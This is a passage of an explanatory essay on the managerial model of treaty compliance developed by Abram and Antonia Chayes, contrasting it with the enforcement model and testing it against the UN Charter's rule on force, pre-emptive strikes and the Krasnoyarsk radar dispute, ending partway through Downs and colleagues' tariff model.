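# The managerial model of treaty compliance and deliberate decisions to use military force

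## What is the managerial model, and which rule on force is at issue?

The managerial model of treaty compliance is a theory in international law and international relations about why states break treaties and what brings them back into compliance. Two American lawyers, Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, developed its best-known version in the early 1990s. They argued that most states intend to keep the treaties they sign, that most breaches are unintended, and that openness, assistance and persuasion correct breaches better than punishment does.

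The Chayeses worked from agreements on matters such as arms levels, tariffs and pollution, where a state may miss a target because a ministry has too few inspectors, or because two governments read the same clause differently. The main rule against the use of force is also treaty law, since it is in the Charter of the United Nations. But a president or prime minister who decides to bomb another country does so deliberately, usually after talking to advisers and with some idea of what the law is. It is therefore unclear whether a theory built on breaches that nobody quite intended can explain deliberate ones, or recommend anything useful about them.

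### Two accounts of why states comply

In the managerial model, a treaty is a joint undertaking that the parties manage over many years, and a breach is a problem in how it is managed. The Chayeses traced most breaches to unclear treaty text, a state's limited capacity (too little money, skill or administrative reach to do what it promised), or the time lag between accepting an obligation and being able to meet it. They wrote in 1991 that noncompliance is "not necessarily, perhaps not even usually, the result of deliberate defiance". The other parties should therefore work with the state to improve its performance by asking for information, hearing its explanation, offering money or expertise, and arguing with it. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) summarize the managerial school and quote the Chayeses: "Persuasion and argument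 are the principal motors of this process."

With the phrase "perhaps not even usually," the Chayeses allowed that some states may break a treaty on purpose. They thought that transparency, the availability of reliable information about what the parties are doing, would work on those states too. A government that plans to cheat expects some benefit from it. If the other parties will probably find out, that expected benefit shrinks, and cheating may no longer be worthwhile even if nobody would impose a sanction afterwards.

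Abram and Antonia Chayes thought sanctions a poor tool. In their main book, *The New Sovereignty* (1995), they argued that treaties seldom give anyone the authority to punish, that states seldom use such authority when they have it, and that it seldom works when they do. Only major powers can impose sanctions alone, and sanctions work mainly against weak or poor countries, which makes the practice look illegitimate. Ronald Mitchell, a political scientist of the same school who studied oil pollution from tankers, added that when a state answers one breach with another, the retaliation is hard to aim. If one country lets its tankers pollute the sea and a second does the same in reply, the second harms every coast, including those of states that kept the rules, and may barely affect the offender. Retaliation can also set off a feud that does more harm than the original offence, which may have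 been minor.

In the enforcement model, states are tempted to break treaties and comply when they would lose more from a breach than they would gain, so treaties need credible penalties. Scholars who take this view often picture a treaty as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by breaking the bargain whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both kept it. Two states that agree to cut tariffs are in roughly that position, because each would like to sell freely in the other's market while protecting its own producers. If they deal with each other year after year, fear of losing the bargain can keep them both in compliance. Downs and colleagues describe a simple scheme in which state A observes the treaty unless state B violates it. After even a modest violation, A drops its own commitments for a set period or, in the harshest version, permanently.

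The condition for such a threat to work can be written in one line. Let G be what a state gains by cheating once, L what it loses in each period of punishment, T the number of those periods, and d the discount factor, meaning the value today of one unit that arrives a period from now. Cheating does not pay if

G ≤ L × (d + d² + … + dᵀ)

Downs and colleagues set the discount factor, d, at 0.95 in their calculations. Suppose that, at that value, a state could gain 10 by cheating and would lose 4 in each period of punishment. It would cheat if the punishment lasted two periods, a loss of about 7.4 in today's terms, but comply if it lasted three, a loss of about 10.8. The penalty has to hurt the violator at least as much as the violation helped, but it need not be fair, resemble the offence or match the harm to the other party.

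States can enforce treaties in this sense without a world police force. Downs and colleagues count several ways to penalise a violation. A state can link one issue to another, as the United States did with the Soviet Union in Henry Kissinger's time. It can go to a trade organisation's dispute panels, or act alone under its own statutes, as the United States did to protect fisheries and wildlife. In the European Union, domestic law provides some of the enforcement.

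Much of the disagreement between the two camps is about what kind of problem treaties mostly address. Some treaties solve coordination problems. Once states have agreed who broadcasts on which radio frequency, a state that uses its neighbour's frequency jams its own signal as well as its neighbour's, so it has little reason to break the agreement and good reason to accept correction. Penalties are almost unnecessary in such cases. In a prisoner's dilemma, states always have a reason to break the agreement, and a promise without a penalty invites cheating.

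### The authors and the treaties they had in view

Abram Chayes was a Harvard Law School professor who served under President Kennedy as Legal Adviser, the State Department's chief lawyer, including during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Antonia Handler Chayes was Under Secretary of the Air Force under President Carter and later president of the Consensus Building Institute, an organisation that mediates public disputes. They were married and wrote about compliance together. Both had experience with military decisions, yet they put little weight on coercion.

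The Chayeses set out the model chiefly in two texts. "On Compliance", a 1993 article in *International Organization*, gives a short version of the argument. *The New Sovereignty* develops it over some four hundred pages, dealing first with coercion and then with management. The title reflects their view that a modern state exercises its sovereignty largely by being a member, in reasonably good standing, of the many arrangements that govern international life. A government that cares about its standing has a reason to explain itself when others question its conduct, and the Chayeses based their account of persuasion on this.

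The book's subtitle limits its subject to "international regulatory agreements". The parties to a regulatory treaty manage a continuing problem, such as ozone loss or arms levels, by applying its rules over years. The Chayeses covered agreements on climate change, nuclear proliferation, trade, satellite communications, endangered species and intellectual property, but drew most of their material from security, trade and the environment.

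The Montreal Protocol of 1987, on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is one such treaty. It originally required industrial countries to freeze their consumption of the main chemicals and then halve it in steps by the end of the 1990s. Developing countries had ten extra years. A country that fell behind could explain why, get help and catch up. In arms control, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 had a standing commission in which American and Soviet officials could question each other about puzzling activity before either government accused the other of cheating. The parties to both treaties expected to keep dealing with one another under the same rules for a long time, and some friction over compliance was routine.

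### The Charter's rule on force

The United Nations Charter (1945) is the founding treaty of the United Nations, and nearly every state is a party to it. Article 2(3) requires members to settle their international disputes peacefully. The related Article 2(4) forbids them to threaten or use force against another state's territory or political independence. It also forbids any other force between states that conflicts with the UN's purposes.

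The ban covers threats as well as attacks, so a government can breach it with an ultimatum before any fighting starts. It applies only between states, so other law governs a government's fight against rebels on its own territory. A single air raid on another country's territory falls under the ban just as an invasion does.

The Charter's ban on force has two express exceptions. One is force authorised by the Security Council, the fifteen-member body with the main responsibility for international peace. Under Chapter VII, the Council can find that a situation threatens or breaches the peace, order economic sanctions, and, if it judges those inadequate, authorise military action. In November 1990 it authorised states to use force if Iraq did not leave Kuwait by the following January.

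A resolution of this kind needs nine votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it by voting against it. An abstention is not a veto. A permanent member may vote on enforcement measures even when its own conduct is the subject, so the Council cannot authorise force against any of the five, or order one of them to stop a war, unless that state lets the resolution pass. The five can also use the veto to shield their allies.

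The other exception is self-defence. Article 51 preserves the right of a state to defend itself, alone or with others, "if an armed attack occurs", until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. Customary law also requires the force to be necessary and proportionate. Lawyers disagree over how early the right begins. Wilmshurst (2005), in a set of principles for the London research institute Chatham House, describes the view that a state may act to avert an imminent attack as widely, though not universally, accepted. Wilmshurst adds that a state with a legal right to use force may still have reasons of prudence or principle not to.

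Article 51 also requires a state that uses force in self-defence to report it to the Security Council immediately. In practice, the state sends a letter to the Council's president, and the UN circulates it to all members. The state does not need permission first, and the Council does not have to approve the letter. Still, this duty to report and give reasons is close to what the Chayeses recommended for regulatory treaties, and it is the only ordinary managerial procedure in the Charter's rules on self-defence.

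### Preventive and pre-emptive strikes

A state carries out a pre-emptive strike to stop an attack it believes is about to begin, and a preventive strike to stop a danger that may arise later.

Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967 is the usual example of pre-emption. Egypt had moved troops into Sinai, sent away the UN peacekeepers there and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping. On the morning of 5 June, Israeli aircraft destroyed most of the Egyptian air force on the ground. Historians still argue about how close Egypt was to attacking, but the reasoning was pre-emptive, since Israel's case for striking was that Egypt was about to. In June 1981, Israeli aircraft bombed the Osirak nuclear reactor near Baghdad before it had begun to operate. This raid was preventive because Israel feared that Iraq would use the reactor to make nuclear weapons in the years ahead, and did not claim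 that Iraqi forces were about to attack.

Lawyers do not use the terms "anticipatory", "pre-emptive" and "preventive" self-defence consistently. *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption*, a chapter in an Oxford handbook on the use of force, distinguishes all three. Anticipatory self-defence answers an attack that is about to happen, as when an enemy is preparing to launch its missiles. Pre-emptive self-defence is aimed at a tangible course of action that will shortly grow into an attack, and preventive self-defence at a serious threat further off. *Preventive Attack*, an article in a Slovak law journal, uses "anticipatory" and "pre-emptive" interchangeably for a response to an imminent and unavoidable threat, and contrasts both with preventive action against a remote or hypothetical risk. The two-way division is easier to remember, and it matches the clear difference between 1967 and 1981.

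The choice of word has legal consequences because many more lawyers will defend force against an imminent attack than against a distant one, so advocates choose the word that helps their case. An article in the journal Justice that defends Israel's legal position cites the 1967 war as a precedent for Israel's attack on Iran in June 2025.

Timing also matters to the managerial model, because reporting, inspection and argument take months or years. A government that expects missiles within the hour has no time for them. Management does at least have time to work when a government is considering a preventive strike because it fears a bomb five years from now, since that government could in principle try all three.

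### The Charter as a treaty

Since the Charter is a treaty, it is fair to test a theory of treaty compliance on it. The managerial model, however, was meant to explain compliance with regulatory agreements. *The New Sovereignty* discusses military and economic sanctions under treaties, the field in which the Security Council has its powers, as part of its case against relying on coercion.

The Montreal Protocol required each party to reduce a quantity by a set date, so a party could partly comply. Article 2(4) forbids an act, with no baseline year, no grace period for poorer members and no fund to help states comply. A state complies only as long as it refrains from that act, and a handful of people can end its compliance in one night. Other parties can help a state get a late factory conversion back on schedule, but they cannot undo an air raid.

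A strike on a weapons programme usually involves a regulatory treaty as well as the Charter. When Israel bombed Osirak, Iraq was a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and had accepted safeguards, the accounting and inspections by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nuclear material is not diverted to weapons. The managerial model can therefore apply both to the attacker's compliance with the Charter and to the target's compliance with the arms treaty. Good evidence that the target is complying might weaken the attacker's motive before anyone orders a strike.

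## Why do states breach treaties, and what does the model prescribe?

The managerial model assumes that states have a general propensity to comply with their treaties. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) admit that nobody can prove this. Lawyers often repeat the American scholar Louis Henkin's remark that nearly all nations keep nearly all of their obligations nearly all of the time, but Chayes and Chayes knew of nobody who had produced figures to support it, and it is hard to see how anyone could. Iraq, for example, invaded Iran in 1980 and Kuwait in 1990, but did not invade Turkey or Jordan in those years. To calculate Iraq's rate of compliance, a researcher would have to decide how much weight to give each invasion relative to peace with its other neighbours.

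The opposite claim, that states keep their word only when it suits them, is no easier to test. Realists, who defend it, now count among a state's interests its reputation and the other side's continued compliance, so they can explain any decision after the event. Chayes and Chayes therefore chose their assumption for its usefulness. A realist who wants better compliance has to change states' incentives, which in practice means sanctions, and may overlook the committees, reports and aid programmes through which officials handle most breaches. That is a fair reason to let the propensity to comply guide where to look, but it remains an assumption, and Chayes and Chayes do not claim that it will lead to compliance in any particular instance.

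### Grounds for expecting compliance

Government decisions take staff work, meetings and political attention. Following a rule the government has already accepted takes less effort than reweighing its advantages and disadvantages every month, so officials tend to reopen the question only when something important seems to have changed. Ministries also work by routine, and a ratified treaty becomes part of that routine. An official who dislikes the treaty will usually argue about what a clause means, because anyone who proposes to break the treaty outright "bears a heavy burden of persuasion", as Chayes and Chayes put it.

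The next reason to expect compliance is that treaties reflect the interests of the states that join them. A treaty binds a state only if the state consents, and a long negotiation gives many people a chance to change the text first. For the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, the State Department drafted the American position and then cleared it with the departments of Commerce and Energy, the environmental, space and budget agencies, the trade representative and others. Chayes and Chayes think that officials partly discover what the national interest is through this work. Officials who will later run the treaty also have a reason to write rules they can live with. Many of the officials at meetings of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the post-war treaty on trade barriers, in its first decade had helped draft it, and a violation would have embarrassed them personally.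 If breaches of a treaty are endemic, Chayes and Chayes suspect that the original bargain was a poor one.

Negotiation does not always align states' interests. States spent more than ten years negotiating the Law of the Sea Convention, and landlocked countries as different as Switzerland and Nepal formed a bloc to protect their share, but a new American administration then rejected the result. A government's interests may also change by the time it has to carry out a treaty. Chayes and Chayes concede this, but reply that the other parties by then expect the government to comply, so it has to consider how they will react. It may also have alternatives to breach, since the parties to many regulatory treaties can change technical annexes by vote or let a treaty body reinterpret the text.

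The remaining ground for expecting states to comply is their sense of obligation. Chayes and Chayes illustrate it with the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. Without that treaty, the Soviet Union could lawfully have built a large missile defence, and the United States would have responded with its own defence or some other military or political move. Building the same defence in breach of the treaty would have provoked general hostility and damaged cooperation for years. Chayes and Chayes also point to the care with which governments negotiate, since it would make little sense to argue for years over wording that nobody felt bound by. This care is weaker evidence than it looks, because a government that cared only about penalties would also haggle over the wording, which determines when other states may penalise it.

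### Ambiguity, capacity and time lag

If states mean to comply, their breaches need an explanation. Chayes and Chayes accept that some are deliberate. Circumstances may change, or a government may sign a human rights treaty to please an audience without ever intending to carry it out. They think such cases are infrequent, citing the political scientist Robert Keohane, who surveyed two hundred years of American foreign relations and identified only forty "theoretically interesting" cases in which an inconvenient commitment raised a serious question of compliance. That number gives some sense of scale but not a rate of breach, because Keohane selected interesting cases from one country's history. Chayes and Chayes attribute most other apparent breaches to ambiguity, limited capacity or time lag.

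Treaties are ambiguous partly because drafters cannot foresee every case. Negotiators who disagree may also settle on a phrase that each side can read in its own way. Drafters can add detail. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 ran to two or three pages, while the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in 1991, was the size of a telephone book. But detail helps only up to a point, because a long list of prohibitions suggests that anything missing from it is allowed. Courts settle disputes over meaning within most countries, but a tribunal can generally settle one between states only if the parties consent. Until then, a government acting in good faith can keep to its own reading.

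The most detailed example in Chayes and Chayes concerns American tests under the ABM Treaty. The Reagan administration's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) aimed to build a missile defence based in space. On the traditional reading, the treaty forbade testing "components" of such a system. The administration preferred a broader reading that would have permitted full development and testing, but Congress insisted on the traditional one. The Defense Department then set up a legal unit, nominally independent of SDI, to check every planned test against internal rules. The unit usually approved a test on the grounds that the device's low power, or some other design limit, kept it from working as a component. The testers knew about these limits, but outsiders could not necessarily observe them. The rules were also secret, and no Soviet lawyer had seen them. Chayes and Chayes doubt that the United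 States would have accepted the same argument from Moscow.

The American lawyers in this episode worked conscientiously to stay within the treaty, though a Soviet observer could still reasonably have suspected a breach. But their work helped advance a programme whose aim was a system the treaty banned. Other examples in the article look even less like honest confusion. After the first strategic arms agreement of 1972, the United States put opaque shelters over missile silos during building work, although it had promised not to obstruct verification by deliberate concealment. GATT forbade import quotas, so the Nixon administration persuaded Japanese steelmakers to limit their American sales "voluntarily". Officials in these cases knew roughly what the agreements allowed and acted close to the limit. Chayes and Chayes maintain that governments often offer rival interpretations in good faith,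 but grant in a footnote that good faith and evasion are often both present.

Capacity matters most when a treaty aims to change private behaviour. A government that promises to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 30 per cent has to change how companies generate power and what people drive. It needs a law, detailed regulations, technical judgement, inspectors and money. Rich states can fail at this too. Iraq's secret nuclear programme had suppliers in the United States and West Germany, although both governments presumably had as much will and ability to control such exports as any government.

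The main example of limited capacity is missing reports under the Montreal Protocol. The parties had to report their annual consumption of the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) that damage the ozone layer. Four years after the signing, only about half had done so fully. The parties appointed a group of experts, who found that most of the others were developing countries without the knowledge or technical skill to collect the figures. This is good evidence for the model. Most developing countries had ten extra years to meet the limits on consumption, so they had little unlawful consumption to hide, and lack of means is a more likely explanation than cheating. The argument is much weaker for a treaty that only requires restraint because, as Chayes and Chayes themselves observe, any state, however poor, can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere.

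Soon after signing a treaty, a state can look non-compliant even when it is moving at about the expected speed, because factories need new equipment and parliaments need to pass laws. Careful drafters allow for this delay. START gave the parties seven years to reduce their arsenals, in phases of three, two and two years. The 1985 ozone convention required only cooperation, mainly on research and the exchange of information. The Montreal Protocol added cuts in 1987, and in 1990 the parties agreed to end CFC consumption by 2000. Starting with modest obligations let governments bring in hesitant states early, and they tightened the rules as the science became firmer.

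Chayes and Chayes stretch the idea of time lag furthest when they describe human rights treaties as an extreme case of it. Many states have ratified these treaties and still fall far short of them. Chayes and Chayes credit the treaties with helping to inspire the revolutions of the 1980s against authoritarian governments in Latin America and Eastern Europe, which would mean the delay eventually ended. But they also say that some governments never seriously meant to comply. A slow government and an insincere one can look the same from outside for years, so time lag is hard to refute as an explanation while the delay lasts.

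### Defences and acceptable compliance

Abram and Antonia Chayes, writing as lawyers, suggest that ambiguity, incapacity and time lag are "defenses" as well as causes, meaning that a state accused of a breach can offer them to excuse or justify its conduct. If a developing country fails to send its ozone figures and pleads that it has nobody to collect them, the other parties can accept the plea. Strictly speaking, the country has then not violated the treaty, provided it acted in good faith. Diplomats seldom make these arguments before a judge, but in Chayes and Chayes's account their exchanges are structured much like a legal case.

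The label matters in practice because, under the general law of treaties, a material (serious) breach by one party gives the others grounds to suspend or end the treaty. If they accept an excuse instead, the treaty survives. Perez (1996), a former State Department lawyer, argues in his review essay *Who Killed Sovereignty* that the Chayeses had largely dropped this legal vocabulary in their 1995 book. They instead asked mainly how much non-compliance a treaty could bear, and proposed adjusting that level as a state's interests changed. Perez remarks, half in admiration, that they had betrayed their profession.

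Chayes and Chayes explain an "acceptable" level of compliance by comparing it to road traffic. On American interstate highways, the average driver goes perhaps ten miles an hour over the speed limit, and the police, content to keep speeding within bounds, seldom stop anyone within that margin. Chayes and Chayes think the parties to a treaty also tolerate some violations, and that how much they tolerate depends on the subject, the stakes and the moment. For years American presidents sent Congress long lists of alleged Soviet arms control violations but made no serious move to leave the treaties. The United States was much stricter about the spread of nuclear weapons, and in the 1970s it pressed South Korea and Taiwan into ending projects for plants that could have extracted plutonium from used reactor fuel.

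An economist would increase spending on enforcement until the last unit cost as much as the extra compliance was worth. According to the managerial model, nobody can measure either quantity for a treaty, so governments decide politically how much compliance to require. They are most likely to demand more when one breach could make the whole treaty collapse. The parties to the convention on trade in endangered species usually tolerated breaches, but in 1989, after a steep fall in the number of East African elephants, they banned the ivory trade. The convention allowed any party to opt out, and the ban would have had little effect if Japan, a major importer, had done so. The United States and several European countries insisted that Japan join the ban, and it did.

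This account describes diplomatic practice well, but it provides no independent standard for judging compliance. Parties may tolerate a breach because it is harmless or because they can do nothing about it, and the level of compliance counts as acceptable in both cases. High compliance measured this way cannot show how much a treaty changed states' behavior. Critics also suspect that states mostly sign treaties that are easy for them to keep.

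### Remedies and jawboning

The remedies in Chayes and Chayes largely follow from the causes of noncompliance. Better dispute settlement procedures reduce ambiguity by letting someone rule on a treaty's meaning or help the parties agree on it. Technical help and money make up for a lack of capacity. The Montreal Protocol was the first treaty under which the parties undertook to pay a significant part of developing countries' compliance costs. Drafters deal with time lag mostly in advance, through transition periods and rising targets. Transparency is useful throughout, because governments whose performance is visible are more likely to bring their policies into line with the treaty over time.

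One of the article's best examples fits none of its causes of noncompliance. From 1954, an international treaty limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea with their ballast water. Compliance was poor, and the responsible UN agency repeatedly tightened the limits with modest results, because nobody could easily check what a captain did in mid-ocean. In 1978 the agency instead required new tankers to have separate ballast tanks, which keep oil and ballast water apart. The tanks were expensive, but shipping authorities could see whether a ship had them, and compliance came close to 100 per cent. Captains had understood the old rule and could have followed it. The new rule removed the opportunity to cheat, and it worked without subsidies for offenders or heavier fines. This is a stronger success for the managerial model than the ozone reports, because it dealt with deliberate breaches.

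When a breach persists, the parties turn to jawboning, which the managerial model treats as the characteristic form of international enforcement. Jawboning begins with suspicion, so someone first has to notice the conduct. Dai (2002), in *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes*, describes how this varies across regimes: the IAEA sends inspectors, most human rights bodies rely on governments' reports about themselves, trade bodies rely on complaints from states, and in many environmental regimes private groups find the breaches. Dai attributes these differences to whether the victims of a breach can easily detect it and whether their own government wants to protect them. On that reasoning, an exporter shut out of a foreign market will quickly find an official to take up the case, while a prisoner whom the state has tortured will not.

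The other parties then ask the suspected state for its reasons. It can hardly refuse to answer, because silence looks like guilt. Officials, experts, rival governments and the press examine the answer in public and in private. If the state claims that the rule is unclear, the parties can clarify it. If it says it lacks the resources to comply, they can provide money or staff, and if it says it needs more time, they can set a timetable. By this point, a state that wanted to comply will usually have done so. An unwilling state has run out of excuses, and conduct that at first looked ambiguous now looks like defiance. It must conform or openly flout the rule, which Chayes and Chayes call "a very uncomfortable position for even a powerful state". They cite the Krasnoyarsk radar as an example and suggest that Iraq's repeated retreats in confrontations with UN weapons inspectors after 1991 may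 be another.

The Chayeses attribute the discomfort to a state's concern for its standing among other states and to the personal embarrassment of its officials. Perez retells a story from their book about Richard Smith, the lead American negotiator on the Montreal Protocol, who once had to take back a promise of aid to poorer countries and told them it was the hardest thing he had ever had to do. Perez doubts that shame works so reliably in every culture, and argues that discussion is poorly suited to conflicts over basic values. For example, some members of the whaling convention wanted to protect whale stocks so that hunting could continue, while others thought commercial whaling immoral. Better discussion was unlikely to bring the two groups to agree.

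North Korea was a hard test of jawboning. It joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, accepted the required safeguards years late, in 1992, and gave notice of withdrawal in 1993 after the IAEA asked to inspect suspect sites. Under heavy international pressure, it suspended the withdrawal just before it took effect. In October 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze and eventually dismantle its existing reactors in return for two modern ones and interim energy supplies. The Chayeses cited North Korea in their book as a state that, even in its isolation, could not wholly resist escalating pressure. In Perez's reading, other states both insisted on North Korea's legal duties and managed its gradual return to compliance. But North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

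### The case against sanctions

In the article, Chayes and Chayes object to sanctions chiefly because they are expensive and hard to organise. In their 1995 book, they add an argument based on the causes of breach. In a passage that Perez quotes, they write that most non-compliance comes from "the lack of capability or clarity or priority", and that coercion is therefore "as misguided as it is costly". A penalty does not train the staff a state lacks or clarify a treaty's terms. The argument applies less well to priority, because a government that gives a treaty low priority has made a choice, and a penalty might well lead it to choose differently.

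*The New Sovereignty* extends its case against sanctions to military sanctions under treaties, including force authorised by the Security Council. It argues that sanctions usually need a great power to take the lead, which seldom happens, so they are applied sporadically and unevenly. The UN's record on military action fits this. In its first fifty years the Council backed a full-scale war to reverse an invasion only twice, over Korea in 1950 and Kuwait in 1990. The United States led both coalitions, and the Council could act on Korea only because the Soviet Union was boycotting its meetings. Iraq's invasion of Iran in 1980 brought no comparable response. The book's claim that sanctions seldom work fits the record less well, since the coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991.

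Several of the article's success stories also involve threats. Japan resisted years of exhortation in the International Whaling Commission, and agreed to a temporary halt to whaling only when the United States threatened trade sanctions. On ivory, the United States again hinted at trade sanctions, and the other parties let Japan understand that they would not hold their next meeting in Kyoto if it opted out. Reputation, which the model emphasises, probably mattered too, since Japan's environment minister spoke of avoiding isolation. Chayes and Chayes openly report these threats. They want less emphasis on coercion "except in egregious cases", which include much of what their critics care about.

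### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The ABM Treaty let each superpower keep only a small missile defence. Large radars take years to build, so a network of them deep inside a country could have been the first step towards a forbidden nationwide defence. The treaty therefore required new early-warning radars to stand on the edge of a country's territory and face outward, where they could detect an attack but were less useful for guiding interceptors. The Soviet Union had already built Pechora-type radars up to 400 kilometres from the border, which was arguably still the edge, and the United States had not reacted. According to Chayes and Chayes, some observers thought this silence encouraged Moscow to go further.

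By the summer of 1983 an American satellite had photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The Heritage Foundation's *Soviet SALT Cheating* (1983) attacked the Reagan administration for failing to protest. The site was about 700 kilometres from the Mongolian border, and the radar pointed north-east across Soviet territory. *What matters at Krasnoyarsk*, in The Christian Science Monitor, explained that to get the same coverage lawfully, the Soviet Union would have had to build in the far north-east of Siberia, where the climate made construction and staffing very difficult. The article argued that Moscow should have negotiated with Washington for some leeway on the location. The Soviet government could have raised the matter in the treaty's Standing Consultative Commission, but went ahead with the site instead.

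When the Americans objected, Soviet officials replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed. The two governments argued about it for more than five years, in the Commission and in other diplomatic channels, according to an American statement of August 1988 that the Federation of American Scientists (1988) reproduces. The Soviet excuse convinced fewer and fewer people, which is the isolation that jawboning is meant to produce. Even prominent American supporters of arms control, including the former defence secretary Robert McNamara and the diplomat George Kennan, publicly criticised the Kremlin over the radar, according to the specialist blog Arms Control Wonk (2019).

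American diplomats also looked for a way to make it easier for the Soviet Union to back down. *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, a State Department memorandum to Secretary of State George Shultz, suggested that the Soviet Union could dismantle the radar and salvage part of its investment for other uses. The two governments would issue a joint statement on the ABM Treaty at the same time. By the treaty's review meeting in August 1988, the American position had hardened. The Soviet negotiator Viktor Karpov offered, among other things, to modify the radar. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks, the American side told him that there would be no joint statement unless the two sides resolved the matter. Soviet officials also offered to remove the electronics if the United States kept to a strict reading of the treaty for another ten years.

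The meeting ended without a settlement. The United States then declared that new agreements on strategic weapons and space defences would be impossible while the radar stood. It also threatened to call the radar a material breach, which would have helped establish a legal basis for leaving the treaty, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*. In October the Soviet Union stopped construction, and Mikhail Gorbachev proposed turning the site into an international centre for space research. The new administration of George H. W. Bush continued to demand the radar's demolition.

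In September 1989 Gorbachev promised Bush in a letter that the Soviet Union would dismantle the radar unconditionally. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told Secretary of State James Baker that it was an early-warning radar after all, and that the Soviet Union had chosen the site for convenience and to save money. The following month Shevardnadze publicly admitted that the station was "an open violation", as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. Workers had begun dismantling the thirty-storey building by May 1990, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990). The ABM Treaty remained in force throughout, and Chayes and Chayes add that the United States never seriously pursued withdrawal.

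Whether this counts as a success for management depends on how one classifies the American linkage. A supporter of the managerial model can point out that the United States did not build an illegal radar of its own in response, stated exactly what would cure the breach, and could have ended the pressure as soon as the Soviet Union complied. A government may also hesitate, out of ordinary caution, to sign a new arms treaty with a partner that is openly breaking an old one.

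But withholding something the other side wants until it complies is a penalty, even if the motive is partly caution, and Downs and colleagues count linkage as one. Gorbachev wanted a treaty to reduce strategic weapons, so the delay hurt him. Dai reports in a footnote that Downs and colleagues found the expectation of punishment important to compliance with some American-Soviet arms agreements, although those agreements had no formal enforcement provisions. Chayes and Chayes do not really dispute that the delay was a penalty, since they call the American response to the radar "a significant enforcement effort".

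It is harder to say how much the penalty contributed. Construction continued through five years of argument, then stopped within about two months of the American ultimatum. But Gorbachev had also been changing Soviet foreign policy since 1985, and in the same period Shevardnadze admitted that the invasion of Afghanistan had been a mistake. The radar was also hurting Moscow regardless of the penalty, because it had strengthened the American argument for SDI, as The Christian Science Monitor noted in *And in Moscow*. Most plausibly, argument and penalty worked together. Years of questioning discredited the space-tracking story and made it clear that only demolition would be enough, while the linkage gave Gorbachev a strong reason to accept it.

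It also mattered that the breach was slow. A radar of that size takes many years to build, and the Soviet Union stopped work before the radar was operating. The United States had time to keep arguing, and the Soviet Union could still undo the violation by dismantling the building.

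## Is the model right about ordinary treaties?

In the best-known attack on the managerial model, Downs and colleagues agree that states usually comply with regulatory treaties and that the other parties seldom punish violations, but they reject the conclusion that punishment is unnecessary. Governments choose which treaties to sign. If they avoid the ones they would be tempted to break, compliance will be high and penalties rare, whether or not penalties matter.

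### The school orchestra and depth of cooperation

Downs and colleagues explain the problem with a story about a school board member who suspects that music budgets are a waste. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75 per cent, and fifteen in a rival district that has cut nothing. The orchestras in both districts make similarly few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals do not improve orchestras. But she has ignored what they were playing. An orchestra with little time to rehearse can avoid embarrassment by choosing easier music, such as Haydn instead of Mahler, and she cannot detect that change by counting mistakes.

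The mistakes in this story correspond to treaty breaches, and the rehearsals to enforcement. Counting breaches introduces selection bias, because researchers see only the treaties that states were willing to conclude, which are not a random sample of those they could have concluded. A treaty's terms may also depend on how much enforcement its drafters expect, so researchers cannot treat terms and enforcement as independent.

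To compare treaties fairly, Downs and colleagues propose measuring their difficulty by depth of cooperation, meaning how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. (Trade economists use "depth" differently, for rules that reach into domestic regulation.) A treaty that requires a 30 per cent cut in pollution is shallow if emissions were about to fall by 28 per cent anyway. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the treaty, so the researcher has to assume that either the conditions at signing or the earlier trend would have continued. Downs and colleagues admit that both estimates are crude.

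Some treaties with excellent compliance require very little of their members. Raustiala (2000) points out in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation* that for most of their history, the international whaling agreements set quotas at roughly the catch the industry wanted. Reported compliance was almost perfect, although evidence later emerged that the Soviet Union had falsified its figures. In the 1990s, economic collapse brought former Soviet states into full compliance with many pollution treaties without any effort. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires many of its members only to continue not building nuclear weapons, so a high average rate of compliance is weak evidence of how the few seriously tempted states will behave.

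Chayes and Chayes mention in a footnote that the parties kept to the whaling quotas while the whale population crashed. They still defend compliance as "a fair first approximation" to a treaty's effectiveness, because governments usually write treaties to reduce a problem. The approximation is reasonable when experts have set the treaty's targets with the problem in mind, but it fails when the industry has in effect set them.

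They also answer the complaint that states sign only what suits them. They argue that a long negotiation changes what governments want, so a government's behaviour without the treaty is not a fixed baseline, and that a loose agreement may be the start of more serious work. But in the same passage they write that important states may refuse strict rules if compliance looks doubtful, and that negotiators may then settle for something more general. Downs and colleagues describe almost exactly this mechanism. The two sides differ over whether shallow treaties tend to deepen later, and whether they can do so without penalties.

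### Why deeper treaties need stronger penalties

Downs and colleagues model the prisoner's dilemma over tariffs using two countries that trade with each other repeatedly. Without a treaty, both charge tariffs of 100 per cent. A treaty requires both to cut their tariffs by the same amount, and each must then decide in every period whether to comply.

At first, each country's tariff is at the level it likes best, given what the other charges. A small cut costs it very little, but each further point costs more than the last because it moves further from its preferred level. Cuts in the other country's tariff, meanwhile, bring it a roughly steady gain. In an appendix, Downs and colleagues approximate these payoffs with a quadratic formula. If x is the size of the cut, it follows from their formula that a country's benefit in one period when both comply is

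B = ax − mx²

and that its extra gain from cheating while the other complies is

G = kx²

where a, m and k are constants that depend on the country's economy and politics, and a and k are positive. Doubling a small cut therefore roughly doubles the benefit of the treaty, but it quadruples the temptation to cheat.

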